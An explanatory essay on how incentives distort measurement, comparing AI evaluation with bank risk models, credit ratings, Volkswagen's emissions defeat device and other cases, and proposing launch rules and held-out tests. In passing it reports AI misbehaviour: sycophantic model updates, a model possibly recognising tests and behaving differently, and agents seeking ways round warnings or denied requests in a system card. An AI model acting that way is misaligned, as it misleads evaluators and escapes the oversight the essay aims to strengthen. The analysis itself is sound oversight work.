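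Ali and colleagues heard similar complaints three years later. Product teams were usually friendly, but they had launch deadlines, and the ethics staff had no authority to require changes. Product managers controlled time and budget. Companies based decisions on a few headline metrics, which staff called "North Star" metrics, and employees expected to be promoted for improving them.

One interviewee had interned at a company whose business depended on engagement. His team had to show that leaving the product alone would cost the company more money than slowing users down, but he never saw strong enough evidence of this. Anyone who wanted less engagement had to predict the financial consequences, while nobody had to prove that more engagement was good for users. If an AI company treated a reward signal this way, the signal could stay in place for years without anyone defending it. This is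 one intern's recollection, and it doesn't concern a chatbot's training.

Some of the conflict may also be imaginary. Product teams feared that fairness work would make their models less accurate, but an interviewee who worked in trust and safety had not seen that happen.

Other staff tend to regard product managers as the people in charge, but they describe themselves as having less power. Smith and colleagues found that product managers saw their role as upholding standards set by senior managers. Some assumed that another team had already checked the ethical questions. If engineers leave a decision to product managers, and product managers leave it to executives or a compliance team, a bad metric can survive even though nobody chose it for profit. But one product manager also tied the problem directly to careers, explaining that anyone who can't ship can't get promoted.

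In Smith and colleagues' survey, people who reported clear incentives for responsible use were more likely to report audits, bias tests and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from models. The link was not significant for two less demanding practices, protecting private data and documenting models. This fits the theory that people need a reward for demanding work that doesn't help them ship. But the same respondents reported both the incentives and the practices, and a conscientious company may have more of both.

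### Incentives or missing tools

When Smith and colleagues asked what made it hard to use generative AI responsibly, respondents chose from a list:

- 76.6 per cent chose a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like.
- 46.2 per cent chose a lack of resources or tools.
- 39.3 per cent chose a lack of training.
- 37.0 per cent chose a lack of incentives.

Respondents could tick as many items as they liked, and nobody asked them which mattered most, so the results don't show that unclear definitions matter twice as much as incentives. Since 27.4 per cent ticked "none", at least 4 per cent must have ticked both "none" and a lack of clarity, which suggests that some people rushed. Only about half of the respondents described themselves as product managers.

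*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. More than 120 mentioned that companies often gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 found that the people doing it lacked expertise or training, so at least 81 reported both. The two problems are hard to separate because a company that gives this work low priority also has little reason to train people for it.

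The counts don't show how common either problem is, since each study counts once whatever its size, and researchers often interview similar people. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues also found improvement. Companies now employ more specialists, and in a few recent studies, managers had begun to judge some staff partly on how well they documented their work, which encouraged those staff to keep doing it well.

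In Zhou and colleagues' survey, nearly half of the academics put a lack of suitable datasets among the three things that most limited their evaluations. Academics have no product to launch, so product targets can't explain their answers. The figure was 70 per cent among non-academics, but the difference may simply be because they had harder products to test.

Practitioners' accounts point most clearly to incentives when people knew about a problem and someone with a launch date or a target to meet chose not to act. They point to the difficulty of the work when colleagues can't agree on what "good" means or can't trace a bad score to its cause. Lack of time, perhaps the most common excuse, fits either explanation, because a team may run out of time when the work is hard or when a manager gives the time to something else.

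### Who speaks and who stays silent

Ali and colleagues interviewed fewer than one in six of the people they contacted. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. For those who took part, describing a particular test result was riskier than describing the general pressure to launch. Confidentiality therefore removes the details that would best distinguish a distorted metric from an honest mistake.

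*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives several reasons why staff at the leading AI companies might censor themselves even with an outside reviewer. They may fear breaking a contract or creating legal trouble, and they may share in the rewards when the company releases a model or rises in value. Employees who own shares lose money if a damaging story lowers the share price. Employees may also sincerely judge the company's choices more favorably, as the auditors and advisers in the laboratory experiments did with their clients' accounts.

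Fear of losing a job has the same effect. Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher whose departure from Google was widely reported, as an example of the risk. Whistleblower protection might reassure some of them. None of these studies was designed to sample the teams that train the leading models, so the New York Times's interviews with OpenAI employees remain unusually close to the decisions about reward models and evaluation metrics.

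People who have left can often speak more freely, but their experiences may be worse than is typical. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees quit a company where he had started the AI ethics work, partly because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day without protection. A colleague who raised a similar concern and won the argument would have had less reason to leave. Former staff may also describe practices that have since changed. Their criticisms can still be right, even when they have a grievance, and none of these studies tested how much they differ from people who stay.

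Practitioners who stay at their companies can be just as partial as those who leave. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, but academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

Differences in who agrees to talk can greatly change the results of interviews. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees have seen a target distort a metric. If 20 per cent of those 300 and 5 per cent of the others give interviews, 63 per cent of the interviewees will describe a distorted metric. If the 300 are afraid to talk and the two rates are reversed, only 10 per cent will.

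## Measurement failures in other industries

Banks, accountants, carmakers and schools have worked with high-stakes measures for much longer than AI companies. Some of their failures are documented in enough detail to help distinguish the effects of incentives from honest mistakes.

| Case | Who chose the measure | Who paid for the measuring | Who exposed the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of mortgage securities | Rating agencies | Banks selling the securities | Nobody, until homeowners defaulted |
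| Enron's accounts | Accounting standard-setters | Enron | Journalists, investors and an employee |
| Banks' risk models | Banks, with supervisors' approval | Banks | Economists with loan records |
| Volkswagen's diesel emissions | Regulators | Volkswagen | University engineers |
| Chicago school tests | The school district | The school district | Economists with answer sheets |
| Wells Fargo's sales | Executives | Wells Fargo | Newspaper reporters |
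| Facebook's engagement metric | Executives and data scientists | Facebook | Its own researchers, then a leak |

### When the measured company pays

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. During the American housing boom of the 2000s, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold slices of the income. The lower slices absorbed losses first, and this cushion allowed agencies to give the top slices their best rating, triple-A. If an agency required a 20 per cent cushion on a $100 million pool, the bank could sell $80 million of triple-A securities. If a rival required only 15 per cent, the bank could hire the rival instead and sell $85 million.

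In October 2007, Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of the rating agency Moody's, told his board that some sectors gave rating work to whichever agency asked for the smallest cushion against losses, and that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes his remarks. An official inquiry into the financial crisis later found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

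The credit rating agencies' failure was partly honest error, because their models drew on decades in which house prices had not fallen nationwide. But the economists John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from other debts, and found that one agency often gave triple-A ratings to a larger share of a security than its own model supported. A bad forecast of house prices can't explain those overrides, which favoured the issuers.

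In 2010 Congress ordered yearly inspections of credit rating agencies. It also considered having an independent board assign an agency to each security, but regulators never adopted the idea, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them. A study of corporate bonds by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that ratings after the law were lower and less informative, with more false warnings, which suggests that the agencies became more cautious but not more accurate.

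In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied corporate bonds, rather than mortgage securities, as Fitch grew in a market dominated by Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Where Fitch grew more, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings tracked bond prices less closely. Many politicians had hoped that competition would improve ratings.

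The ratings also became worse at predicting default. When Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition gave rating agencies less reason to protect their reputations, because it reduced the future profits a good reputation could bring. They checked whether Fitch had grown in industries where default was harder to predict, but accounting ratios predicted default as well in the industries where it grew as in others. Bae, Kang and Wang, however, later used another method to account for differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The safest conclusion is that competition does not reliably improve a measure when the measured party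 chooses who measures it. AI developers who can choose among several evaluators are in a similar position.

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and exaggerated profits while the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved its accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and noted that fees could reach $100 million a year. Soon afterwards, Andersen removed an internal expert from Enron matters because Enron had complained about him. The expert had objected to Enron's accounting. That November, Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by $586 million, and within a month it was bankrupt.

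In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a public board to inspect auditors, barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and made each company's independent directors responsible for hiring its auditor. The audited company still pays the auditor, whereas in the Gujarat experiment a central fund paid.

Oversight of auditors in the United States has had mixed results. The number of American companies correcting their published accounts peaked in 2006 and then fell for years, which could mean that auditing improved or that companies admitted fewer mistakes. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found serious gaps in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024, although they deliberately pick risky audits. The accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection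 from people who had worked at the board, and its staff went back over those files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million fine in 2019. An AI company that learned which questions were in a held-out test set could similarly prepare its model for them before the evaluation.

### Banks that build their own measure

Banks that use internal risk models are the closest match to AI companies that write and run their own evaluations. Both design the measure they are judged by, understand it better than anyone checking it, and get more freedom when the result is good. They can also influence the result without lying, through many small technical choices.

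A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. Supervisors had to approve the models, and many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of settings.

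*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) relies on the fact that German supervisors approved banks' credit risk models one group of loans at a time. For several years, the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements did not. A firm might also borrow from two banks and have one loan of each kind. Both banks estimated the firm's chance of default, but only the bank whose capital requirement depended on that estimate gained from a low number.

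For the same firm in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 per cent lower when their capital requirements depended on those estimates. If a bank whose requirement was unaffected put a firm's risk at 0.38 per cent, a bank whose requirement depended on the estimate would typically put it at 0.27 to 0.30 per cent. Yet the loans whose estimates affected capital requirements did not turn out to be safer. Behn and colleagues also grouped the loans by reported risk and calculated how much capital banks would have needed if they had used actual default rates.

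| Reported risk of the loans | Capital required at reported risk | Capital required at actual default rates |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.9% | 6.1% |
| Second lowest | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Second highest | 6.7% | 9.4% |
| Highest | 13.5% | 14.3% |

Across the unsecured loans in the study, the shortfall was €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent of the capital the rules required. Most of it came from the loans that banks reported as safest. Required capital rises fastest with estimated risk for these loans, so a small cut in the estimate saves the most money.

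Several other results point to incentives. Banks with little capital gained the most from low estimates and underestimated defaults the most, while the best-capitalised banks overestimated them. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as less risky, which suggests that they knew the true risk. A company's published number is easier to judge when compared with a number the company uses to make money. For an AI company, this might mean comparing how safe its report says a model is with how much access it gives the model to its own systems.

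The bias was concentrated in new loans. The banks did not just lower their existing estimates, which supervisors would have noticed. Banks underestimated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. There was no such difference among loans whose capital requirements did not depend on the models. Behn and colleagues suspect that banks left out unfavourable "soft" information, such as a loan officer's doubts about a firm's management. An approved model can therefore give biased results without anyone changing it, because people choose its inputs. An AI evaluation has similar inputs, including the prompts, the number of attempts and the rules for excluding a failed run.

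A more innocent explanation is a selection effect, like the luck involved in picking the highest score. If ten banks assess a firm honestly, the most optimistic one may offer the cheapest loan and win the business, so only its estimate appears in the records. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but it doesn't easily explain the higher interest rates. They don't accuse the banks of outright fraud, and their evidence can't show whether supervisors were captured by the banks or overwhelmed. Supervisors examined hundreds of models one by one and did not see the interest rates.

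*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) found a similar pattern in American data. It compared the risk estimates of 15 banks that shared the same large loans, 14,870 of them in all. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, by as much as one percentage point on average across a portfolio. The link remained when each bank was compared with itself over time, which suggests that it wasn't just a result of some banks being bolder by nature, and so holding less capital and seeing less risk. These banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, so they were less informative.

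The bias was largest for safe borrowers in Germany but larger for risky ones in America, and both teams explain their result by the shape of the same capital formula. Behn and colleagues note that a small cut in estimated risk saves more capital on a safe loan, while Plosser and Santos note that a risky loan needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. Because the formula is used to explain opposite results, it isn't strong evidence for either explanation, and the case for incentives rests mainly on the comparisons between banks and between groups of loans.

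Neither approval nor the threat of punishment prevented the bias. In *Banks' Next Top Model* (2022), Sizova used records of model revisions to show that the actual penalties gave banks little reason to improve their models and failed to deter misreporting. Banks also use models to report their trading risk. Begley and colleagues found that these reports were least informative when the financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need them to be right (*Is bank risk under-reported?*, World Economic Forum, 2015).

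Regulators have tried two remedies, one of which was to re-examine the models. From 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB) carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The ECB (2021) reported more than 5,000 faults and raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital they must hold, by 12 per cent, or €275 billion, for the models it checked. This is far below the 76 per cent shortfall in Germany, but the two figures cover different loans, years and kinds of correction. The ECB concluded that banks could keep their models if they repaired them. The review found and corrected errors, but it took about five years and was the largest project in the history of ECB banking supervision.

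The other remedy limits how much a bank can gain from its own model. Under a 2017 international agreement, the total from internal models can't fall below 72.5 per cent of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives €100 million, a model that gives €60 million lowers the bank's total by €27.5 million instead of €40 million. This "output floor" reduces the reward for bias without anyone having to prove that the model is biased. The drawback is that once a bank has reached the floor, it gains nothing from a more accurate model either. An AI equivalent would be a standard outside test that limits how much a company's own evaluation can count in its favour.

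Political decisions may determine whether the floor is properly tested. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the United States has rejected it, leaving the European Union with difficult choices. One option is to make temporary relief permanent, which *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) says would offer banks the biggest cut by 2033.

American regulators want to go further for lending. According to Covington's *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms* (2026), the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would abolish the "advanced approaches", which rely on banks' internal models. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, expects a final vote in December 2026.

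But banks would keep their models for trading risk, with a standard formula as a fallback. Hill (2026), in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Risk-Based Capital Proposals*, says the rules would encourage banks to use such models, subject to a new test of whether they work as intended. Regulators would thus keep banks' own measures of trading risk, which Begley and colleagues found least informative in a crisis. One reason to keep them is that a standard formula can miss how one trade offsets the risk of another. Taking a measure away from the party that knows most about it also loses some of that knowledge.

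### Tests that can be recognised or taught to

American regulators limited the nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, that a car could emit in a fixed laboratory driving test. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as steering wheel position, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Engineers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions when they tested three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then confessed in September 2015 when regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. About 11 million cars had the software.

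Since September 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass emissions tests on real roads, where the route and traffic vary, as well as in the laboratory. Regulators at first allowed them to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Roadside sensors have since recorded much lower emissions from diesel cars approved under the new test than from those approved shortly before it. The reform worked because it measured pollution in ordinary use, which is what people wanted to know, and because software can't easily distinguish a road test from ordinary driving.

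Meta's special version of Llama 4 for Arena was a milder case of the same problem, because Meta had labelled it experimental. An AI model might also learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without an engineer intending it, which would make the difference in its behaviour harder to trace to a decision.

Fixed measuring dates can have the same effect as a fixed driving cycle. The largest American banks must hold extra capital based on their size and complexity, and some of the indicators are measured on the last day of the year. A bank can lower them for that day and let them rise again in January. The Federal Reserve now proposes to use daily or monthly averages. Similarly, an AI company that checked a model only on the day of its release would miss the effects of any later updates.

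Teachers in Chicago had both a motive and an opportunity to change their pupils' test results. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and pupils in some grades had to pass a test to move up. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils gave suspiciously similar strings of answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. A summary of the same research, NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, gives 3 to 5 per cent. Small changes in incentives strongly affected how often cheating occurred.

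The district then tested the method in spring 2002 by retesting about 120 classrooms under close supervision. Some were suspected of cheating, some had made large gains without suspicious answers, and some were chosen at random. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classrooms, while the other classes with large gains mostly kept them. Treating every large gain as fraud would therefore have punished the district's best teachers. Levitt later wrote that Chicago dismissed about a dozen teachers and that cheating fell by more than 30 per cent the following year.

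Scores can also rise without anyone changing answer sheets. In separate work, Jacob found that Chicago's results on the high-stakes test rose sharply after 1996, but that younger pupils did no better on a state exam with lower stakes. Much of the gain came from skills specific to the test and from greater effort on the day. A search for suspicious answers would not have found this, since the pupils had answered the questions honestly. Jacob found it by comparing the results with those from a test that nobody had prepared for, and AI teams can make the same comparison for their models.

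### Targets for staff and weights for an algorithm

The American bank Wells Fargo wanted each household to hold eight of its products, and it gave branch staff daily sales goals. Many employees met those goals by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The Los Angeles Times reported on the sales pressure in 2013. In September 2016, regulators fined the bank $185 million. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years. Its consultants later estimated that there might have been 3.5 million unauthorised accounts.

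Managers also had warnings. According to an investigation for the bank's independent directors, managers called the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. They could also see that customers were putting money into a smaller share of new accounts. This was an easy check on the quality of sales, but bonuses depended on the number of accounts. OpenAI's evaluations of deception had similarly little influence on its launches in early 2025.

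Wells Fargo abolished its product sales goals in October 2016, and customers opened 44 per cent fewer current accounts that month than a year earlier. Some of this drop came from customers avoiding a disgraced bank, so it overstates the effect of the goals. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing, and it lifted the restriction in June 2025 after judging that Wells Fargo had improved its controls. This penalty makes it impossible to tell how much abolishing the goals would have achieved alone.

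Facebook's case is closer to AI training, because the target guided software as well as people. In January 2018 the company changed how it ranked posts to favour "meaningful social interactions". Internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021 show that a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people were. Before those adjustments, a post with 20 angry reactions and 20 long, furious comments would earn 700 points, compared with 200 for a post with 200 likes.

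Facebook changed its formula for ranking posts partly because its researchers believed that exchanges with friends were better for people than passively watching videos, and partly because the company was worried that users were commenting and posting less. Mark Zuckerberg warned that people would spend less time on the site as a result. Facebook's researchers soon found that the new formula rewarded outrage, and one European political party told the company that it had increased the share of its posts that were negative from about half to 80 per cent. People outside the company had begun to optimise for the formula's weights, as AI developers do for Arena's voters.

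Facebook repeatedly cut the weight of the angry reaction, and in September 2020 set it to zero. According to documents reported by the Washington Post, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before. Commercial incentives don't explain the three-year delay well, unless executives wrongly expected a loss. They better explain a decision in 2020, when staff proposed removing a related boost for posts likely to spread. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not launch the change widely if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, a metric that Facebook had introduced for the sake of users' well-being.

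### A contest in which the scores held up

Scandals are a biased sample, because measures that stay accurate under pressure rarely make the news. The measure used in the Netflix Prize stayed accurate and made the news anyway. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to predict customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system. Tens of thousands of teams entered over three years.

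Netflix withheld about 2.8 million ratings from the teams competing for its large cash prize and split them into two halves. Teams could submit predictions once a day and see their score on one half, which determined the public leaderboard. Netflix awarded the prize based on the other half, and nobody outside the company knew which ratings were in which half. After three years of competition, the winning team had improved on Netflix's system by 10.09 per cent on the leaderboard half and 10.06 per cent on the other, so the leaderboard had barely overstated its progress.

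Several conditions made this possible. Each half had about 1.4 million ratings, so luck had little effect, and the limit on submissions slowed down anyone trying to learn the answers from the scores. Netflix had good reason to want an accurate measure because it was paying for the improvement, and the teams being measured had no say in the test.

Netflix never used the full system that won the Netflix Prize, its contest to predict customers' star ratings more accurately. It later explained that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work, and that its business was moving to streaming, where predicting ratings mattered less. Keeping the test data secret can stop contestants from tuning their systems to it, but somebody still has to check whether a better score is useful.

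### How far the comparison carries

AI is harder to measure than loans or emissions. A loan either defaults or doesn't, and engineers can weigh nitrogen oxides in grams, but helpfulness and flattery have no agreed unit, so there may be no later event that proves a score wrong. Behn and colleagues could compare banks' estimates with five years of defaults, from 2008 to 2012, while an AI company may replace a model within months, before anyone has a long record of the harm it did. The bank studies could detect a modest average bias only because they had both a common unit and a record of losses. A bias of the same size in a company's own rating of its chatbot could go unnoticed.

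In other ways, AI evaluations are easier to check. Anyone with access to a model can ask it the same question a thousand times, whereas a lender can't repeat a loan to see whether the outcome changes. Suppose a company's evaluation finds that a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, but the true figure is 75 per cent. If the company and an outsider each used about 1,100 random questions of the same kind, comparing their results would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. Running these tests costs far less than 200 on-site investigations.

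An outsider's retest is useful only if it uses the version that customers use, as the engineers did when they tested ordinary Volkswagens. Neither a retest nor the published scores can show why a company chose a particular reward signal.

Enron, Volkswagen and Wells Fargo are known because they were extreme. The Chicago and German bank cases are better evidence of how common distortion is, because the researchers examined large numbers of classrooms and loans, not only those involved in a scandal. Outright cheating occurred in a small minority of Chicago classrooms, while the German banks' average estimate moved by more than a fifth without evidence of fraud. If AI companies behave in the same way, faked scores will be rare and lenient choices in building and running evaluations will be much more common, so an investigation that looks only for fraud would miss most of the distortion.

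## Reforms inside the company

If lenient choices cause more distortion than fraud does, the most useful reforms settle those choices before anyone knows which answer will help them. A company could adopt all of the reforms below without a new law. Each would take power from someone, and staff who disliked it could try to get around it.

| Reform | Incentive it changes | Who gives up power | Likely way round it |
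|---|---|---|---|
| Launch criteria written before results | Less to gain from reinterpreting a bad result | Executives and product leads | Vague criteria, frequent exceptions |
| A behaviour team that can block a release | An objection becomes costly to ignore | Product leads | Choosing agreeable reviewers |
| Separating those who choose a metric from those it judges | Less reason to pick an easy metric | Post-training researchers, product managers | A shared boss, informal lobbying |
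| Counter-metrics that must not get worse | Less to gain from trading quality for usage | Product managers | Small tests, a convenient baseline |
| Holdouts closed to the training team | Tuning for the test stops paying off | Training team | Leaks, repeated attempts |
| Disclosure of reward signals and discarded candidates | Selective reporting becomes visible | Research leaders | Calling a candidate an "experiment" |
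| Pay not tied to one usage number | Less personal gain from usage | Executives | Promoting people for growth anyway |
| Protected channels for dissent | Speaking up costs less | Managers | Quiet retaliation |

### A launch rule at work

Suppose a company is about to test an update to its chatbot. Before anyone has seen a result, the heads of product and evaluation sign this rule:

1. The update must not reduce the share of users who return the following week.
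2. A separate team will measure how often each model agrees with a user's false claim, using 3,000 random prompts for the current model and another 3,000 for the update.
3. The update passes only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise in agreement lies below 2 percentage points.
4. Only an executive with no usage target may grant an exception, and must give the reasons in a note that all staff can read.

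The company then tries the update on 200,000 users, compares them with another 200,000, and runs the sycophancy test.

| | Current model | Update | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who return the following week | 60.0% | 60.6% | +0.6 points (0.3 to 0.9) |
| Agreement with false claims | 8.0% | 11.0% | +3.0 points (1.5 to 4.5) |

The update fails, because agreement may have risen by as much as 4.5 points. Without the rule, people at a launch meeting would see a clear gain in retention and a model that still resists 89 per cent of false claims. Someone might argue that the prompts are artificial, or that three points are too few to matter. Either argument could be right, but they could have made it before the test, when nobody knew whom it would help.

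A weaker rule might block an update only when the test shows a statistically significant rise. With 200 prompts per model, the interval for the same three-point rise would run from −2.7 to 8.7 points, so the rise would not be significant and the update would pass. A team could therefore get its model through by running a small test, whereas a small test makes the stricter rule harder to pass.

Repeated attempts are harder to guard against. An update that is truly 2 points worse has about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck. A team that submitted 27 such updates, the number of variants Meta tested on Arena, would have a roughly even chance of getting at least one through. The company could limit the number of attempts or test the winner again on fresh prompts. It should also keep comparing updates with the same early model, because a series of small rises can add up even if no single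 update breaks the rule.

Product teams often object that rules like this slow down useful releases, and this one would. Because of noise, an update exactly as agreeable as the current model would fail about 18 per cent of the time. Using 6,000 prompts per model would reduce that to about 2 per cent and so avoid some of the delay. Running more prompts takes little compute compared with training a model, although somebody has to write good ones. The rest of the delay comes from updates that really are more sycophantic but also better in other ways. The exception in the fourth clause covers these cases and makes one named person responsible for the trade-off.

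### Advance commitment in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers have had to make this kind of promise for years. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

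Researchers registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, before publishing, and none of the earlier ones. Registration makes researchers name their main outcome in advance, so they can't measure many outcomes and then lead with whichever worked. Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to lead with those outcomes, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials, or 48 to 56 per cent, close to the 57 per cent of earlier trials.

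Ordinary care for heart patients also improved around 2000, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The Institute's role changed at about the same time. It took a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones themselves. About 60 per cent of trials used placebos in both periods, so Kaplan and Irvin could rule out the possibility that the decline came from comparing new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos. But they don't claim that registration caused the decline. Every trial before 2000 was unregistered and every later one was registered, so their data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed at the time.

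Some psychology journals go further by offering registered reports. Reviewers judge a study's question and methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary studies. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary studies and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

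Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce selective publication and false positives. Researchers might also choose the format to test ideas they doubt or to repeat earlier findings that look shaky, and either choice would lower the success rate even if researchers were no more honest. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, set out to compare registered reports with closely matched ordinary papers because there was still relatively little evidence that the format worked as intended.

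For an AI company, who makes the promise may matter most. In a registered report, the journal's editors commit themselves before seeing the results, as the researchers do. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) looked at preregistered psychology papers in general, most of which involve no promise from a journal, and found a much smaller gap. Of these papers, 64 per cent reported positive results, compared with 79 per cent of other papers. The two comparisons used different samples, so this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that the executives who approve launches should sign the rule themselves, because they can easily ignore a plan that a research team files on its own.

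The comparison with medicine is also limited because doctors can agree on whether a patient has had a heart attack, while people often disagree about whether an answer is flattering. A company that commits in advance to a poor test of sycophancy will report its results honestly, but they will measure something other than sycophancy.

### Vetoes and taste

A behaviour team with a veto could have stopped the GPT-4o update, which its members thought felt off. After that launch, OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour explicitly each time and to let qualitative signals block a release. The best argument against a veto is that this kind of testing involves what OpenAI calls "judgment and taste". A dozen reviewers who dislike warmth could impose that preference on hundreds of millions of people, yet some users thought GPT-5 was cold and missed its more flattering predecessor.

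A company can check whether reviewers are noticing a real difference between models. It could show ten of them the old and new models without labels and ask which flatters more. If they were all guessing, nine or more would pick the new model only about 1 per cent of the time. Agreement among the reviewers would show that the models differ, but not that the difference is harmful. To judge harm, reviewers need a standard set in advance, such as a published description of how the model should behave. They could then block a model for agreeing with false beliefs but not for being chatty.

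OpenAI's own Model Spec recognises both dangers. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the October 2026 version in which OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and also warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. Reviewers run the same risk of paternalism. One safeguard would be to give a reviewer who blocks a launch two weeks to turn the complaint into a test that others can run. The launch would then go ahead unless the test confirmed the problem. In April 2025, two weeks would have given OpenAI time to build at least a rough sycophancy test.

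### Keeping the test away from the team

A veto has little effect if the reviewers' boss has a launch date to meet. This is a risk at OpenAI because its model-behaviour team is part of post-training. A company could instead have evaluation staff choose the sycophancy test and report to somebody with no usage target. Pollution audits in Gujarat support this, because the same audit firms reported more honestly when the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them.

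Evaluators who are separate from the training team know less about the project. German bank supervisors were independent of the banks, but they missed a large bias in risk models that the banks understood much better. Evaluators therefore need access to training records as well as independence from the training team. Even with that independence, evaluators who own shares in the company gain when a launch goes well.

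Evaluation staff could also keep a holdout of tests that aren't used in training. OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on fixed tests of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. After training had finished, OpenAI also wrote several tests of whether the model respects restrictions. In one, an agent ran into a warning or a denied request. The older GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of runs, and Astra did so in 19 per cent.

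A failure rate of 19 per cent is some reassurance that OpenAI didn't build the test for Astra to pass. But OpenAI made both the model and the test, and nothing stops it from training the next model on similar cases. A held-out test stays useful only if evaluators keep replacing its questions and limit how much each result reveals, for example by telling the training team only whether the model passed.

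Disclosure would help people catch choices that a holdout misses. A company could keep a register of every candidate model it tested, the reward signals used to train it and all its results. Colleagues could then see whether a winning score was the best of two or the best of 50, and adjust for luck. Research leaders may reasonably worry that rivals would copy published reward weights. The company could publish the number of candidates and the types of signal, and show the weights only to its own auditors.

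### Pay and promotion

Suppose the product lead in the launch example earns a $50,000 bonus for each percentage point gained in retention, so the update would bring them $30,000. The company could cancel the bonus whenever the model fails the sycophancy test, but the product lead would then have a financial reason to want an easier test. Changing how employees are paid therefore works best when someone else controls the test. It does little for an employee who sincerely mistakes retention for the goal.

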